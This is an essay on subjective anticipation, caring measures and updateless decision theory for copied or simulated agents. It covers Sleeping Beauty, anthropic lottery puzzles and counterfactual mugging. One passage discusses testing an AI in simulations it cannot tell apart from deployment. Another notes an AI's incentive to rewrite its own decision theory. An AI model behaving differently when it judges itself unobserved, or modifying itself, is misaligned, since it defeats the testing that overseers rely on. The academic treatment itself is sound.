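# Subjective anticipation and caring measures for agents that can be copied or simulated

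## What an agent with copies has to decide

Subjective anticipation is an agent's expectation of what it will itself experience next. The idea is easy to apply to a person with one body and one future. It is harder to apply to an agent that has copies, that other people can simulate, or that splits along with everything else, as in the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, where every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch. Some decision theorists therefore leave anticipation out when they ask what such an agent should do. They instead use a caring measure, which is a set of non-negative weights on worlds, branches or moments. Each weight represents how much the agent cares about what happens there, not how likely or real it is. The subject draws on rational choice theory, the philosophy of probability and research on artificial agents, which people really can copy and simulate.

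Suppose a program controls the floodgates of a dam. It runs once on the dam's own computer, and a group of people elsewhere run it a million times in simulations that last a few seconds each. Every run receives the same input, a report that the reservoir is nearly full, and must either open the gates or keep them shut. The program has a complete and correct description of this setup, including the number of runs and what each one controls, but no information about which run it is.

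The program now faces two questions. One concerns location and experience: where am I, and what will I see next, water pouring through the gates or nothing at all because the simulation has stopped? The other concerns choice: how much should each run count when I decide what to do? It is easy to confuse the two, but they come apart quickly. A program that spreads its belief evenly over the 1,000,001 runs will be all but certain that it is inside a simulation. There is a town below the real dam, however, and no town below the simulated ones, so the same program might quite reasonably choose as if it were at the dam. And a program whose designers thought that "where am I?" had no answer would still have to open the gates or leave them shut. (None of this needs a conscious program. "Believe" and "care" can stand for numbers in its decision rule.)

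Cases of this kind are fairly concrete for artificial agents because, as *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out, one can run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory and inspect its source code. Such an agent perceives its surroundings only as a stream of bits, so whoever runs it can in principle supply the same stream in a simulation as in the world. In practice this is easy for a simple task and much harder for an agent with access to, say, its owner's online bank account, because the simulation would need a convincing replica of the bank. A human who learned that the whole visible world was a simulation would have to revise nearly all their beliefs, whereas the dam program, on learning that it was simulated, would revise only its belief about its own place in a world it already describes correctly. Philosophers use the term self-locating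 probability for a degree of belief about which person, copy or moment one is, given what the world as a whole is like.

In a game that Kovarik and colleagues study, an agent can be nearly sure that it is in a simulation and still not value what happens there for its own sake. Two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Before they play, they watch a simulation of themselves playing. The simulated agents first watch a further simulation, and so on, with a small chance at each level (1% in the example) that no further simulation runs and the chain ends. Any given agent is therefore overwhelmingly likely to be simulated. But the payoffs depend only on what the real pair do, and the simulated agents are assumed to care only about their effect on that pair.

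Testing before release has the same structure. In a model from *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a simulator may run an agent up to n times and deploys it only if it behaves as intended every time, while the agent cannot tell which run it is in. An agent that misbehaves one time in ten has about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty such tests (0.9 to the power 50). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses decisions made by software that runs on many machines at once. Such a program might consider what follows if all its copies make the same decision, and it would be a fallacy to assume that only one of them will.

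### Why choices cannot separate probability from caring

The usual account of rational choice is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It needs a number u for how good an act's outcome is in each state, and a weight w, normally a probability, for each state. The expected utility of an act a is the sum of weight times value:

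EU(a) = w(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + w(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

and the agent picks the act with the largest sum.

Now shrink the dam case to one real run and four simulated ones. Opening the gates is worth 40 at the dam and 5 in a simulation. Keeping them shut is worth nothing at the dam and 20 in a simulation, perhaps because the simulators have put up a prize for it. One designer gives probability 0.2 to being at the dam and 0.8 to being in a simulation, and takes the values as they stand. Another gives each possibility 0.5, but multiplies every value at the dam by 0.4 and every value in a simulation by 1.6. Their sums are:

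Open: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 = 0.5 × (0.4 × 40) + 0.5 × (1.6 × 5)

Shut: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 20 = 16 = 0.5 × (0.4 × 0) + 0.5 × (1.6 × 20)

Both designers' programs keep the gates shut, and they would agree about any other pair of options too. Only the product of weight and value matters for choice, so a designer can move a factor from "probability" to "caring" without changing the program's behavior. If the second designer had changed the probabilities and left the values alone, the sums would have been 22.5 and 10, and the program would have opened the gates.

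Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the general proof. We can replace any beliefs with any others, provided that neither set gives a state probability zero, if we multiply the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one. The new probability cancels, so every act keeps its expected utility, and even a complete record of the agent's preferences among acts is consistent with both descriptions. Economists call this the identification problem. Tsakas's example is a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within the year, and she will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays out $100,000 if he does not. An observer who assumed she valued money equally either way would conclude that she thought recovery 90% likely. In fact she values a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers, because they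 can then spend it together. *The shape of incomplete preferences* extends the point to the classic behavioural definitions of subjective probability, which all rest on an assumption about utilities that no choice can test.

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four things that the weight on a possible world might be: a belief about which single world is real, a belief about which of many real worlds one is in, a degree of reality, or a degree of caring. All four enter the expected-utility sum in the same place. Dai leans towards caring, mainly because the weights look arbitrary on every reading and an agent is allowed to have arbitrary values. The proposal to treat the Born rule, which fixes the weights of outcomes in quantum mechanics, as a measure of caring relies on the same freedom to choose values.

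The algebra shows that choices among bets on the states in question cannot distinguish belief from caring, but it does not show that the two are the same thing. People also want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting such choices. In Tsakas's story, the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and an employer who estimated that chance from the wife's insurance decision would get it badly wrong.

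Tsakas also shows how to recover her real belief. Suppose that the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Given his health at the end, his wife does not care which he took, so her bets on "placebo", one conditional on his recovery and the other on his not recovering, reveal her beliefs without distortion. If she thinks that the drug would triple his chances, for example, her bets will imply a 25% chance that he took the placebo if he recovers and a 56.25% chance if he does not. From these figures and the known 50%, one can calculate the original 10%. The method assumes that there is an actual belief to find, and the parties to the dispute disagree about whether a copied program has a belief about its own location over and above the way it chooses.

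Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* takes the interchange of probability and utility further, and its result suggests that a redescription can preserve every choice yet make the "probabilities" useless as a guide to what is evidence for what. Demski plots each event with its probability on one axis and its probability times its utility on the other, and observes that rotating the whole plot changes no preferences. In the worked example, a traveller must take a left or a right path without knowing which of two equally probable worlds this is. The left path leads to a golden city in Left World and to a swamp in Right World. After a rotation of 30 degrees the traveller still goes left, but going left is now evidence for being in Right World, although nothing in the story connects the two. One commenter could not see how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact like this,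 and another preferred to derive probabilities from conditions on coherent belief before bringing in utility. Demski accepts the odd correlation as a consequence of the axioms.

### Sleeping Beauty and beliefs about location

Most philosophical work on self-locating belief uses a puzzle that Elga (2000) describes in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

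Some answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew all along that she would wake at least once, has learned nothing. Others answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 without relying on repetition. Beauty might be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations are equally probable. The researchers could also toss the coin after the Monday waking, since they wake her on Monday whatever happens. If she then learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the toss would still be to come. The two Monday situations are therefore equally probable too, so all three have probability 1/3.

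A defender of 1/2 has to reject the step about Monday. Elga admits that the conclusion is also odd, because Beauty's confidence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although she receives no new information and her mind is working properly. He explains the drop by saying that her location in time, which used to be irrelevant to the coin's outcome, has become relevant to it. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, rejects both answers and proposes a hybrid.

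The two answers come from two general rules. Both count observers, and in Beauty's case the observers are wakings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of observers in it who are in the agent's situation. There are two such wakings on tails and one on heads, so even odds become two to one for tails, and heads gets 1/3. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent treats itself as a random member of the observers in a given world and multiplies the prior by the fraction of them who are in its situation. All the wakings are alike, so the fraction is 1 on both heads and tails, and heads stays at 1/2.

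SSA requires a decision about who counts as an observer, the so-called reference class, and the probability of heads depends on that choice. If Beauty also counts ten ordinary mornings outside the experiment, the experiment's wakings make up 1/11 of the class under heads and 2/12 under tails, and her probability of heads falls to about 35%. If she counts only the experiment's wakings, she must raise heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. She can avoid this by counting only wakings that share her exact evidence, which keeps heads at 1/2 before and after she learns the day. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish the same three positions as generalised thirding (SIA), single halfing and double halfing. How Beauty should bet is a separate question that depends on how the winnings from separate wakings add up.

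In the dam case as first described, SIA and SSA agree, because the program's beliefs about the world are correct and both rules assign equal probability to each run. The rules disagree if the million simulations take place only when a fair coin lands tails. The probability of being at the dam is then about one in 500,000 under SIA, but slightly over one half under SSA with only the program's own runs in the reference class. A designer who wanted the program to act on its self-locating probabilities would have to know which figure to use, and the program's input could not determine that.

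Applying this sort of counting to ourselves leads to the simulation argument, which Nick Bostrom published in 2003. A technologically mature civilisation could run a vast number of simulations of people like us. So unless almost no civilisations reach that stage, or almost none of those that do choose to run such simulations, most minds with experiences like ours are simulated. Someone who cannot tell which of these minds is theirs should then think that they are probably in a simulation. That last step does not require a choice between SIA and SSA, because within a single world both rules divide belief evenly among the observers who share one's evidence. It does require that simulated minds can share our evidence, which means that they can have experiences and that nothing we observe distinguishes us from them. If every simulated person saw something that we do not see, we could conclude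 that we were not simulated, however many of them there were. The dam program meets this requirement by construction.

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, refuses to assign probabilities to questions like these and asks which bet or action is at issue. On this view, anticipating an event means spending time thinking through its consequences, and being surprised means having spent that time on something else. If that is all there is to expectation, an agent that knows how to choose has no further question to answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay raised the natural objection that there is still a question about what one would actually experience. People can care as much as they like about the worlds where their dearest wish comes true, but they generally find themselves in worlds where it doesn't.

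An account that reconciles anticipation and caring would therefore have to give advice on whether to open the gates. It would also have to explain what, if anything, the program should expect to see afterwards, and why what it sees should count as evidence about the world it is in.

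## Subjective anticipation and what copying does to it

A woman with a dentist's appointment on Thursday expects to be in the chair that day. She uses this expectation to plan, so she arranges to leave work early. She also uses it to check her beliefs. If she finds a bakery at the address, her surprise is a sign that she has the wrong street. And because she expects to be the patient in the chair, she dreads the drilling. She may feel sorry for the next patient, but she does not dread that person's drilling in the same way.

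She has no trouble with any of this because only one person on Thursday will remember making the appointment. Copying removes that guarantee. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, imagine a machine that duplicates a sleeping woman called Freya. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. The experimenters then put both back to sleep, erase their memories of the rooms and merge them into a single Freya, who wakes in a third room. Before the experiment starts, what colour should Freya expect to see? Both copies remember her life, so each has an equal claim to be her. But if both are the original Freya, they are also the same person as each other, since identity is transitive, and that is hard to believe of two people in different rooms. It is also unclear whether the merged Freya would be right to say "I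 was in the green room".

Physics does not determine Freya's own chance of seeing green either. An observer who repeated the experiment a thousand times would find a thousand Freyas in blue rooms and a thousand in green ones, which is consistent with any value for that chance. Assigning a value requires an additional rule, and Jones and Müller derive one from two assumptions. The first is Elga's principle of indifference, on which Freya gives equal probability to being each of the copies that share her evidence. The second is that, if all the copies are about to go through the same procedure, learning which one she is should not change her predictions. It follows that if an outcome has probability p, and the experimenters make m copies of Freya when it happens, she should expect to see it with a probability proportional to m × p.

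Suppose experimenters toss a fair coin and duplicate Freya only if it lands heads. Under the indifference principle, she should expect heads with probability 2/3, while her colleague Wigner, who is left alone either way, should expect it with probability 1/2. They know exactly the same things about the coin and can discuss it beforehand, yet Freya should pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and Wigner should not. Jones and Müller do not insist on the principle, which they think is less well motivated than it looks. But it is the rule most people use, and it has a much stranger consequence than this disagreement.

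### A way to win the lottery

*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes a player who is a computer program and buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The lottery is quantum, so on the many-worlds reading every ticket wins in some branch. The player arranges to go to sleep just before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes the player up. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the player, wakes them all for ten seconds to read "You won!" on a screen, suspends them, merges them and restarts the merged program. To merge two copies, the computer compares them bit by bit. It keeps the bits if they all match and deletes the whole program if any differ, so the merged program depends equally on both copies. The winning copies have all had the same ten seconds of experience, so their bits match.

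Before the draw, without the copying, the player should give winning a probability of 10⁻⁹. Now take a moment five seconds after waking. The winning branch has a weight of 10⁻⁹ but contains 10¹² players, and the losing branch has a weight of almost 1 and contains one player. By the counting rule:

P(win at 5 s) = (10¹² × 10⁻⁹) / (10¹² × 10⁻⁹ + 1) = 1000/1001 ≈ 0.999

The player should therefore be nearly certain of waking up to the good news. At fifteen seconds the merge is over and each branch contains one player again, so the same rule gives 10⁻⁹. The trouble is that nobody who has won at five seconds will have lost at fifteen, and the ordinary rules of probability allow us to work out the later figure from the earlier one:

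P(win at 15 s) = P(win at 15 s, given a win at 5 s) × P(win at 5 s) + P(win at 15 s, given a loss at 5 s) × P(loss at 5 s) ≈ 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999

So a player who asks before the draw what to expect at fifteen seconds gets two answers, one about a billion times as large as the other.

One could accept the higher figure and say the trick works. Using a little computing power for ten seconds would then steer the player's future experience into the branch where the ticket wins. Yudkowsky compares this to psychic powers that nobody else can detect. If a thousand players tried it, each would be right to expect to win, even though an onlooker would be right to expect all of them to lose.

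When Yudkowsky put the problem to him, Nick Bostrom suggested accepting both figures, so that the player should anticipate having won after five seconds and having lost after fifteen. This keeps the counting rule but gives up the second equation. Anticipations would no longer combine over time as probabilities do, so a player could not plan for the afternoon by considering what might happen in the morning.

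A more drastic option is to deny that the player has a future to anticipate. On this view, various people will exist at various times, some with memories of the player's life, but no further fact connects any of them to the player wondering about the draw. Yudkowsky objects that it would then make no more sense for him to expect to be himself in five seconds than to expect to be Britney Spears. Selfishness would be incoherent, and a selfish man could jump off a cliff without fear because someone else would hit the ground.

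Perhaps, instead, a trillion identical copies have no more weight than one. This rejects the first equation, but it causes a problem in a very large universe, where random motion will occasionally form a brain exactly like yours, with false memories of a life on Earth. The next experience of such a brain, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain, is likely to be chaotic. If numbers make no difference, one Boltzmann brain counts for as much as all the ordinary brains for which the room stays as it was, and you have no reason to expect the room to stay as it was. The proposal may not even stop the trick. The computer could show each winner a slightly different picture, creating a trillion different experiences, and then make them all forget the picture before the merge.

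The last possibility on Yudkowsky's list comes from quantum mechanics, where splitting a branch divides its weight among the new branches. If the winning branch split into a trillion quantum branches, each would have a weight of 10⁻²¹, and together they would still have 10⁻⁹ before and after any merge, so the equations would agree and the trick would fail. The same rule for computers would divide a program's weight among its copies. Yudkowsky does not see how to write such a rule for machines where the number of processors can change and an operator can move processors from one mind to another. The order of copying would also matter. Copying a program into three at once gives each successor a third of the weight. Copying it into two and then copying one of the two gives the successors a half, a quarter and a quarter, although the same three programs are running at the end.

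### Doing without an answer

The cliff example makes the denial of a personal future look absurd, but a milder version of the denial avoids this problem. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) rejects the idea that survival is all or nothing. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025), Parfit thinks that psychological connections between earlier and later states define the self, come in degrees, and matter more than identity does. On this view, a selfish man has good reason to stay away from the cliff, because the person who hits the ground will have his memories, intentions and character, and Britney Spears will not. Freya also need not ask which of the two copies will be her, since there is nothing to know beyond the fact that each will be connected to her about as closely as she is to herself the next morning.

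This deals with the puzzle about transitivity, since a relation of degree can hold between Freya and two people at once without making them the same person. It helps much less with the lottery, where the player is strongly connected to each of the trillion winners and also to the one loser. Parfit's claim about identity doesn't settle whether a trillion such connections matter more than one, or by how much.

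Wei Dai had worked on the problem since 1997, and reported in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post having tried for some time to make probabilities of anticipated experience work before giving up. Dai thinks that anticipation is an evolutionary adaptation that will become harmful once minds can copy and merge, and that an agent can decide without it by using updateless decision theory, which picks one policy for all the copies together. But Dai also explains why humans cannot simply switch. Suppose that somebody is going to torture you in an hour, and you can spend the hour making 99 copies of yourself who will not be tortured. The counting rule then lowers your expectation of torture to 1%, although one person will still be tortured for just as long. Making the copies does not reduce the amount of torture in the world, but it seems to give you almost everything you want if your wish is not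 to experience torture. People often have wishes of this kind about their own experience, and there is no obvious way to turn them into preferences about what happens in the world. When another reader asked about the puzzle twelve years later, Dai knew of no significant progress.

Armstrong (2011), in *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, proposes measuring anticipation by the trades an agent would make. An agent unsure whether to anticipate being some future copy can ask how many chocolate bars that copy would have to receive for the agent to give up one bar now. Armstrong imagines being one of two identical copies, one of whom will soon die, and says he would certainly give up a chocolate now in return for two for the survivor. He would not make the same deal with a stranger, so the trade picks out something close to anticipation without raising the question of who will "be"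 the survivor. Generosity can distort the result, since the agent may simply like a particular copy, and Armstrong suggests using a competitive game to bring out people's selfish side. The approach places the puzzles about anticipation in the agent's utility function, among its values, but Armstrong does not claim that this solves them.

One reader replied that most people's values are not defined in these terms. People like having a high chance of chocolate, but they have no settled view on whether an extra copy of them who eats slightly worse chocolate makes them better or worse off. Armstrong's method requires such a view. The lottery player would have to decide whether a trillion identical moments of joy are a trillion times as good as one. That question may have an answer, but it would be odd to call the answer the player's chance of winning.

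Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* shows how odd, with chocolate again. Sleeping Beauty, each time she wakes, can choose to receive a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to receive one if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she does not mind which she gets. If two chocolates that she eats and forgets are worth twice as much as one, the answer is 1/3. If she thinks that going through the same experience twice adds nothing, she should look at the chance of getting any chocolate at all. That is 1/2 if she chooses heads. If she chooses the random number, it is p when she wakes once and 1 − (1 − p)² when she wakes twice. The two options are equally good when

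1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

which gives p ≈ 0.382. Her "probability" that a coin landed heads thus depends on her philosophy of repeated pleasures. Matolcsi takes a view between the two, on which the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first.

His account of anticipation and surprise as bets of one's time leads to better advice for the lottery player than the counting rule did. Plans for spending the jackpot are useless during the ten seconds, because the winners can only read a screen, and afterwards only one winner remains, in a branch with a billionth of the weight. The player should therefore plan for losing, however many winners there briefly are.

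As an account of what people mean by anticipation, though, it conflates an event's probability with its stakes. How much planning time an event deserves depends on both, so the same amount of planning could reflect a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. Offices hold fire drills, for example, because a fire would be so serious, even though nobody expects the building to burn down. Surprise seems to depend on probability alone. A coin that lands on its edge surprises everyone at the table, including people with nothing at stake.

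### Making the question fundamental

Müller (2026), one of the two physicists behind the Freya experiment, takes the opposite view in *Algorithmic Idealism*. He begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor calls this a non-question, because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that there will be a computer running a simulation later. Müller thinks the doctor is wrong, because the patient can go through with the procedure and find out. In his view, a theory that provides no expectation at all has left something out. He proposes to take "what should I believe I will experience next?" as the basic question of physics and to derive the external world from the answer.

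The theory has two postulates. The first is that everything about a person at a given moment, including unconscious memories, makes up a pattern that Müller calls a self state. A self state is an abstract object, like a number, and does not need to exist in a world. The second postulate is that the chance of passing from one self state to another depends only on the present state, and is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from it. Müller means these chances as a law of nature, not as anyone's beliefs, and the law applies even to patterns that cannot think.

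In the simplest version, the "bit model", a self state is a string x of zeros and ones, and the next state is x with one more digit on the end. Take a universal computer, feed it random bits as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Apart from a technical correction that makes the chances add up to 1, the chance that the next digit is b is

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x)

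A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs dominate and regularities tend to continue. After n ones in a row, for example, the chance of a zero is typically around 1/n. (UDASSA, a proposal about how much each moment should count, uses the same preference for short programs.) If a computable process produces the digits, these predictions almost surely converge on its true probabilities. Conversely, if the digits follow M, then for any computable process there is a chance of at least 2^−K that they will settle into its statistics for good, where K is the length of the shortest program for the process. To someone whose states did this, the world would appear to have simple laws. Müller can thus claim to predict an orderly external world, which other theories assume.

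The formula does not include the number of copies. A person with a million copies is the pattern they all share, rather than one copy that is unsure which it is. Müller concludes that you should expect life on Earth to carry on as usual, even if Boltzmann brains with your memories outnumber ordinary brains with them by 10¹⁰⁰ to one, because induction from your memories predicts that it will. He rejects the last step of the simulation argument for the same reason. You should not expect a giant face to replace the Moon and announce that it created you, however many simulated people share your present state.

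The trillion copies therefore make no difference to the lottery player. Someone whose memories fit an ordinary lottery should expect to have lost, both at five seconds and at fifteen. Yudkowsky raises a Boltzmann-brain objection to the claim that extra copies add no weight. Müller can reply that chaotic experiences are unlikely because reaching them from the present state takes a long program, rather than because few brains have them. He has no reply yet to the version in which the winners see different pictures and then forget them. Strings only grow in the bit model, so nobody ever forgets anything, and the model cannot describe that merge or Freya's. Müller calls this the erasure problem and is working on a replacement model. A simple split also causes difficulty, because program lengths vary from one universal computer to another and Müller counts as predictions only claims that hold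 for all of them. This still allows predictions about the long run, but it may leave Freya with no definite probability of seeing green.

The theory makes some very strange predictions about simulations. It implies that shutting down a simulation nobody has interfered with does not end the lives of the people in it, since their next states never depended on the computer. If the programmer interferes by putting a giant pink rabbit next to a simulated woman's house, the figure on the screen will react with astonishment, but the woman the programmer had been watching will probably go on to a future without a rabbit. The figure now represents someone else, equally conscious, with the same memories. The dying patient may well wake up in a simulated world if it is simple enough, and may not have needed to pay.

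No outsider could check any of this. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), written jointly by a critic and a defender of the theory, compares the passage from one self state to the next with quantum branching, because nothing outside the person records which way it went, although the chances are supposed to be objective. Müller answers that a theory that gets the public predictions right deserves some trust about the private ones. But the counting rule also agrees with ordinary probability when no one is copied. The theory and the counting rule disagree only about copies, where there is no public evidence, so the choice between them has to rest on simplicity and on which consequences one finds harder to believe.

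### Why expectation seems to answer to facts

Still, Müller takes seriously the question of what an agent will see happen next, which the other responses pass over. Yudkowsky writes that he cannot let go of this question, and that denying any continuity between his experiences would leave him no less confused. He would not adopt updateless decision theory as a substitute, because it would tell him what to do but not what he will see.

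A reader of Armstrong's post argued that people who go through a long series of splits will remember some proportion of outcomes, just as people who toss coins do. The reader asked what that proportion would be when a program is copied repeatedly, and whether it would depend on the algorithm or on the thickness of the silicon in the chips. Another reader replied that there was nothing left to find out, since an outside description already lists which copies remember which frequencies, and gave an example to show that remembered frequencies can be a poor guide to action. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies, B and C, of a subject A. All three guess whether they are A and then learn the truth. A further copy of anyone who guessed correctly gets a cake, and the experimenter then deletes everyone except A. After a thousand rounds, the survivor remembers having been A every time. But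 guessing "not A" was better, because it earned two cakes a round instead of one.

The first reader called this cheating, because it changes the frequencies by killing observers. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and kills you when it lands heads, any survivor remembers only tails, but before each toss you would surely have been right to expect heads half the time. Armstrong and Matolcsi have not explained why that expectation would be right. Dai's evolutionary story explains why people ask what comes next, a habit that was useful to animals with a single future, but not why the habit works so well in quantum branching, the one kind of splitting people may already be going through. If every outcome of a quantum measurement happens, a thousand measurements with a 90% chance of "up" produce a branch for every possible sequence of results, yet physicists who expect about 900 "ups" keep finding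 about 900.

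## How updateless decision theory chooses for all copies at once

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first described updateless decision theory (UDT), a rule for choosing that does not depend on any account of what the agent will experience. A copied agent can use UDT without having such an account, much as physicists can bet sensibly on their next thousand measurements without knowing why they keep finding about 900 "ups".

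Dai asks readers to imagine that they are the decision procedure of an AI. The procedure, S, has its own source code and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. The most immediate consequence of returning Y is the mathematical fact that every program that runs S on X receives Y. If the physical universe is like a huge program that runs S in one or more places, choosing Y means choosing what happens in all of those places. When the dam program returns "open", it opens the real gates and a million simulated ones. It cannot open some and shut others, because every run receives the same input.

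To apply the rule, a designer needs a list of possible worlds with a weight for each, a value for every way that each world's history could go, and some method of working out how those histories depend on the procedure's behaviour. The last item requires knowing where in each world the procedure runs. A policy f is a table with one output for every input that the procedure might receive, and its value is

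V(f) = Σᵢ m(i) × Σₕ P(h | i, f) × u(i, h)

Here m(i) is the weight of world i. The weights add up to 1, and the agent never revises them. The letter h stands for a complete history of a world, P(h | i, f) is the probability that world i will have that history if the procedure follows f wherever it runs, and u(i, h) is how good the history is. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest value and returns f*(x) for its present input x. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a more general formula with a single utility function for the histories of all worlds together. The weighted sum is the special case in which the value of what happens in one world does not depend on what happens in another.

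This calculation doesn't use an answer to the question "which copy am I?" Using one would require a second set of weights, one for each copy within a world, and the formula has no such weights. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) tells readers, "You're all your copies at once." Copies make a difference only through P(h | i, f), because more of a world's history depends on the policy if the procedure runs there more often. The dam program knows its world, so it has one world with a weight of 1 and two policies to compare. One leads to a dry town and a million short simulations in which the gates open, and the other leads to a flooded town and a million simulations in which they stay shut. Knowing its own location would not help the program decide which history is better.

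Dai's original version took the present input as given and looked for the best output, without using a table. Dai later found a simple case in which this fails. Someone copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must pick A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will pick whatever it picks, then it sees no way to win. If it assumes that copy 2 will pick the opposite, then A and B look equally good, so it might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

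The version given above is the revised one, which McAllister describes under Dai's name for it, UDT1.1. The agent sets its input aside and compares whole tables. Of the four tables here, the two in which the copies pick differently tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, and each then looks up the entry for its own number.

### Betting without knowing the day

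Suppose that the researchers offer Sleeping Beauty a bet every time she wakes. She wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. There are two worlds, each with a weight of 1/2, and all the wakings are alike, so her table has just one entry. She will bet once on heads and twice on tails:

V(accept) = 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1 − 1) = 0

V(refuse) = 0

Beauty is indifferent to the bet. Someone who considered a single waking and gave heads a probability of 1/3 would be indifferent too, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) is also zero. *Probabilities are not the right concept* uses this bet to assign her a probability of 1/3 for heads. But the only probability in her own calculation is the fair coin's 1/2, and she has no belief about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. The bet gives 1/3 rather than 1/2 because she loses twice on tails. This figure would change if she did not simply add up the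 money from separate wakings. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory*, a version of UDT for such problems, covers agents who value their copies in other ways.

If her room has a calendar, her table has two entries, one for Monday and one for Tuesday, and she can fill in both before the experiment starts. Accepting on Monday adds 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1), or 50 cents, to the value of her policy. Accepting on Tuesday subtracts 50 cents, because she wakes that day only on tails. The best policy is therefore to accept on Monday and refuse on Tuesday. When she wakes and sees "Monday", she takes the bet, just as she would if she had calculated that heads now had a probability of 1/2. But she only uses the calendar to find the right entry in the table she has already filled in, without recalculating anything.

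### Following a policy instead of updating

When an ordinary Bayesian agent receives evidence, it sets the weight of every world that conflicts with the evidence to zero and scales up the remaining weights to sum to 1. A UDT agent usually makes the same choices without this step. When it compares entries for the input x, most worlds in which x never comes up contribute the same amount whatever the entry is, so they don't affect the comparison. Scaling up the weights of the other worlds would multiply the value of every option by the same number and leave their order unchanged. A commenter on cousin_it's post objected that a blackjack player has no reason to think about the cards they drew in other universes. cousin_it agreed, because how the player plays this hand has no effect on those universes.

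Dai illustrates the point with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it then scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came out. The AI gives equal weight to every possible order of the balls and looks for the policy with the best average score. Take the entry for "one ball drawn so far, red". The AI uses it only in orders that begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is red too, so the best entry is 4/9. In general, the best entry is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is what a Bayesian would say. (In Dai's sample run the AI scores about −7.98 in total. This is the base-2 logarithm of 1/252, and the AI would get the same total for any of the 252 possible sequences of colours.)

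The two methods give different results when what happens in one world depends on what the agent would do in another. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. In Dai's version, an agent has $100, and a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks for the $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $10,000 if so. The values of the two policies are

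V(pay) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 10,100 = 5,050

V(refuse) = 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 100 = 100

A UDT agent pays the $100 even after seeing the coin land heads. An agent that updates first gives the tails world a weight of zero, compares having $0 with having $100, and refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have valued a policy of paying at $4,950 more than a policy of refusing, so by its own earlier judgment, updating costs it that much. Paying is still the better policy when Omega is imperfect, as long as it makes the $10,000 more likely by over one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 is $100.

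One commenter asked how a choice made on seeing heads could matter in a world where the coin lands tails. Another answered that in the tails world Omega works out what the agent would do on seeing heads, and that any faithful way of doing this amounts to running the agent's decision procedure on the input "heads". The tails world therefore contains a run of the procedure with a false input.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they are evidence for. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that these two theories, the most common ones, lead an agent to refuse Omega, even though beforehand the agent would have seen the value of agreeing. An AI that followed either theory would have an incentive to rewrite itself before it met Omega, which is risky.

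Many philosophers would reply that irrational agents sometimes do better than rational ones. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, considers an agent facing two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and is otherwise empty. Even though most agents who take both boxes find the second one empty, Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both, because the agent then gets $1,000 more than by taking only the second. On this view, a policy's success does not show that each choice under it is rational.

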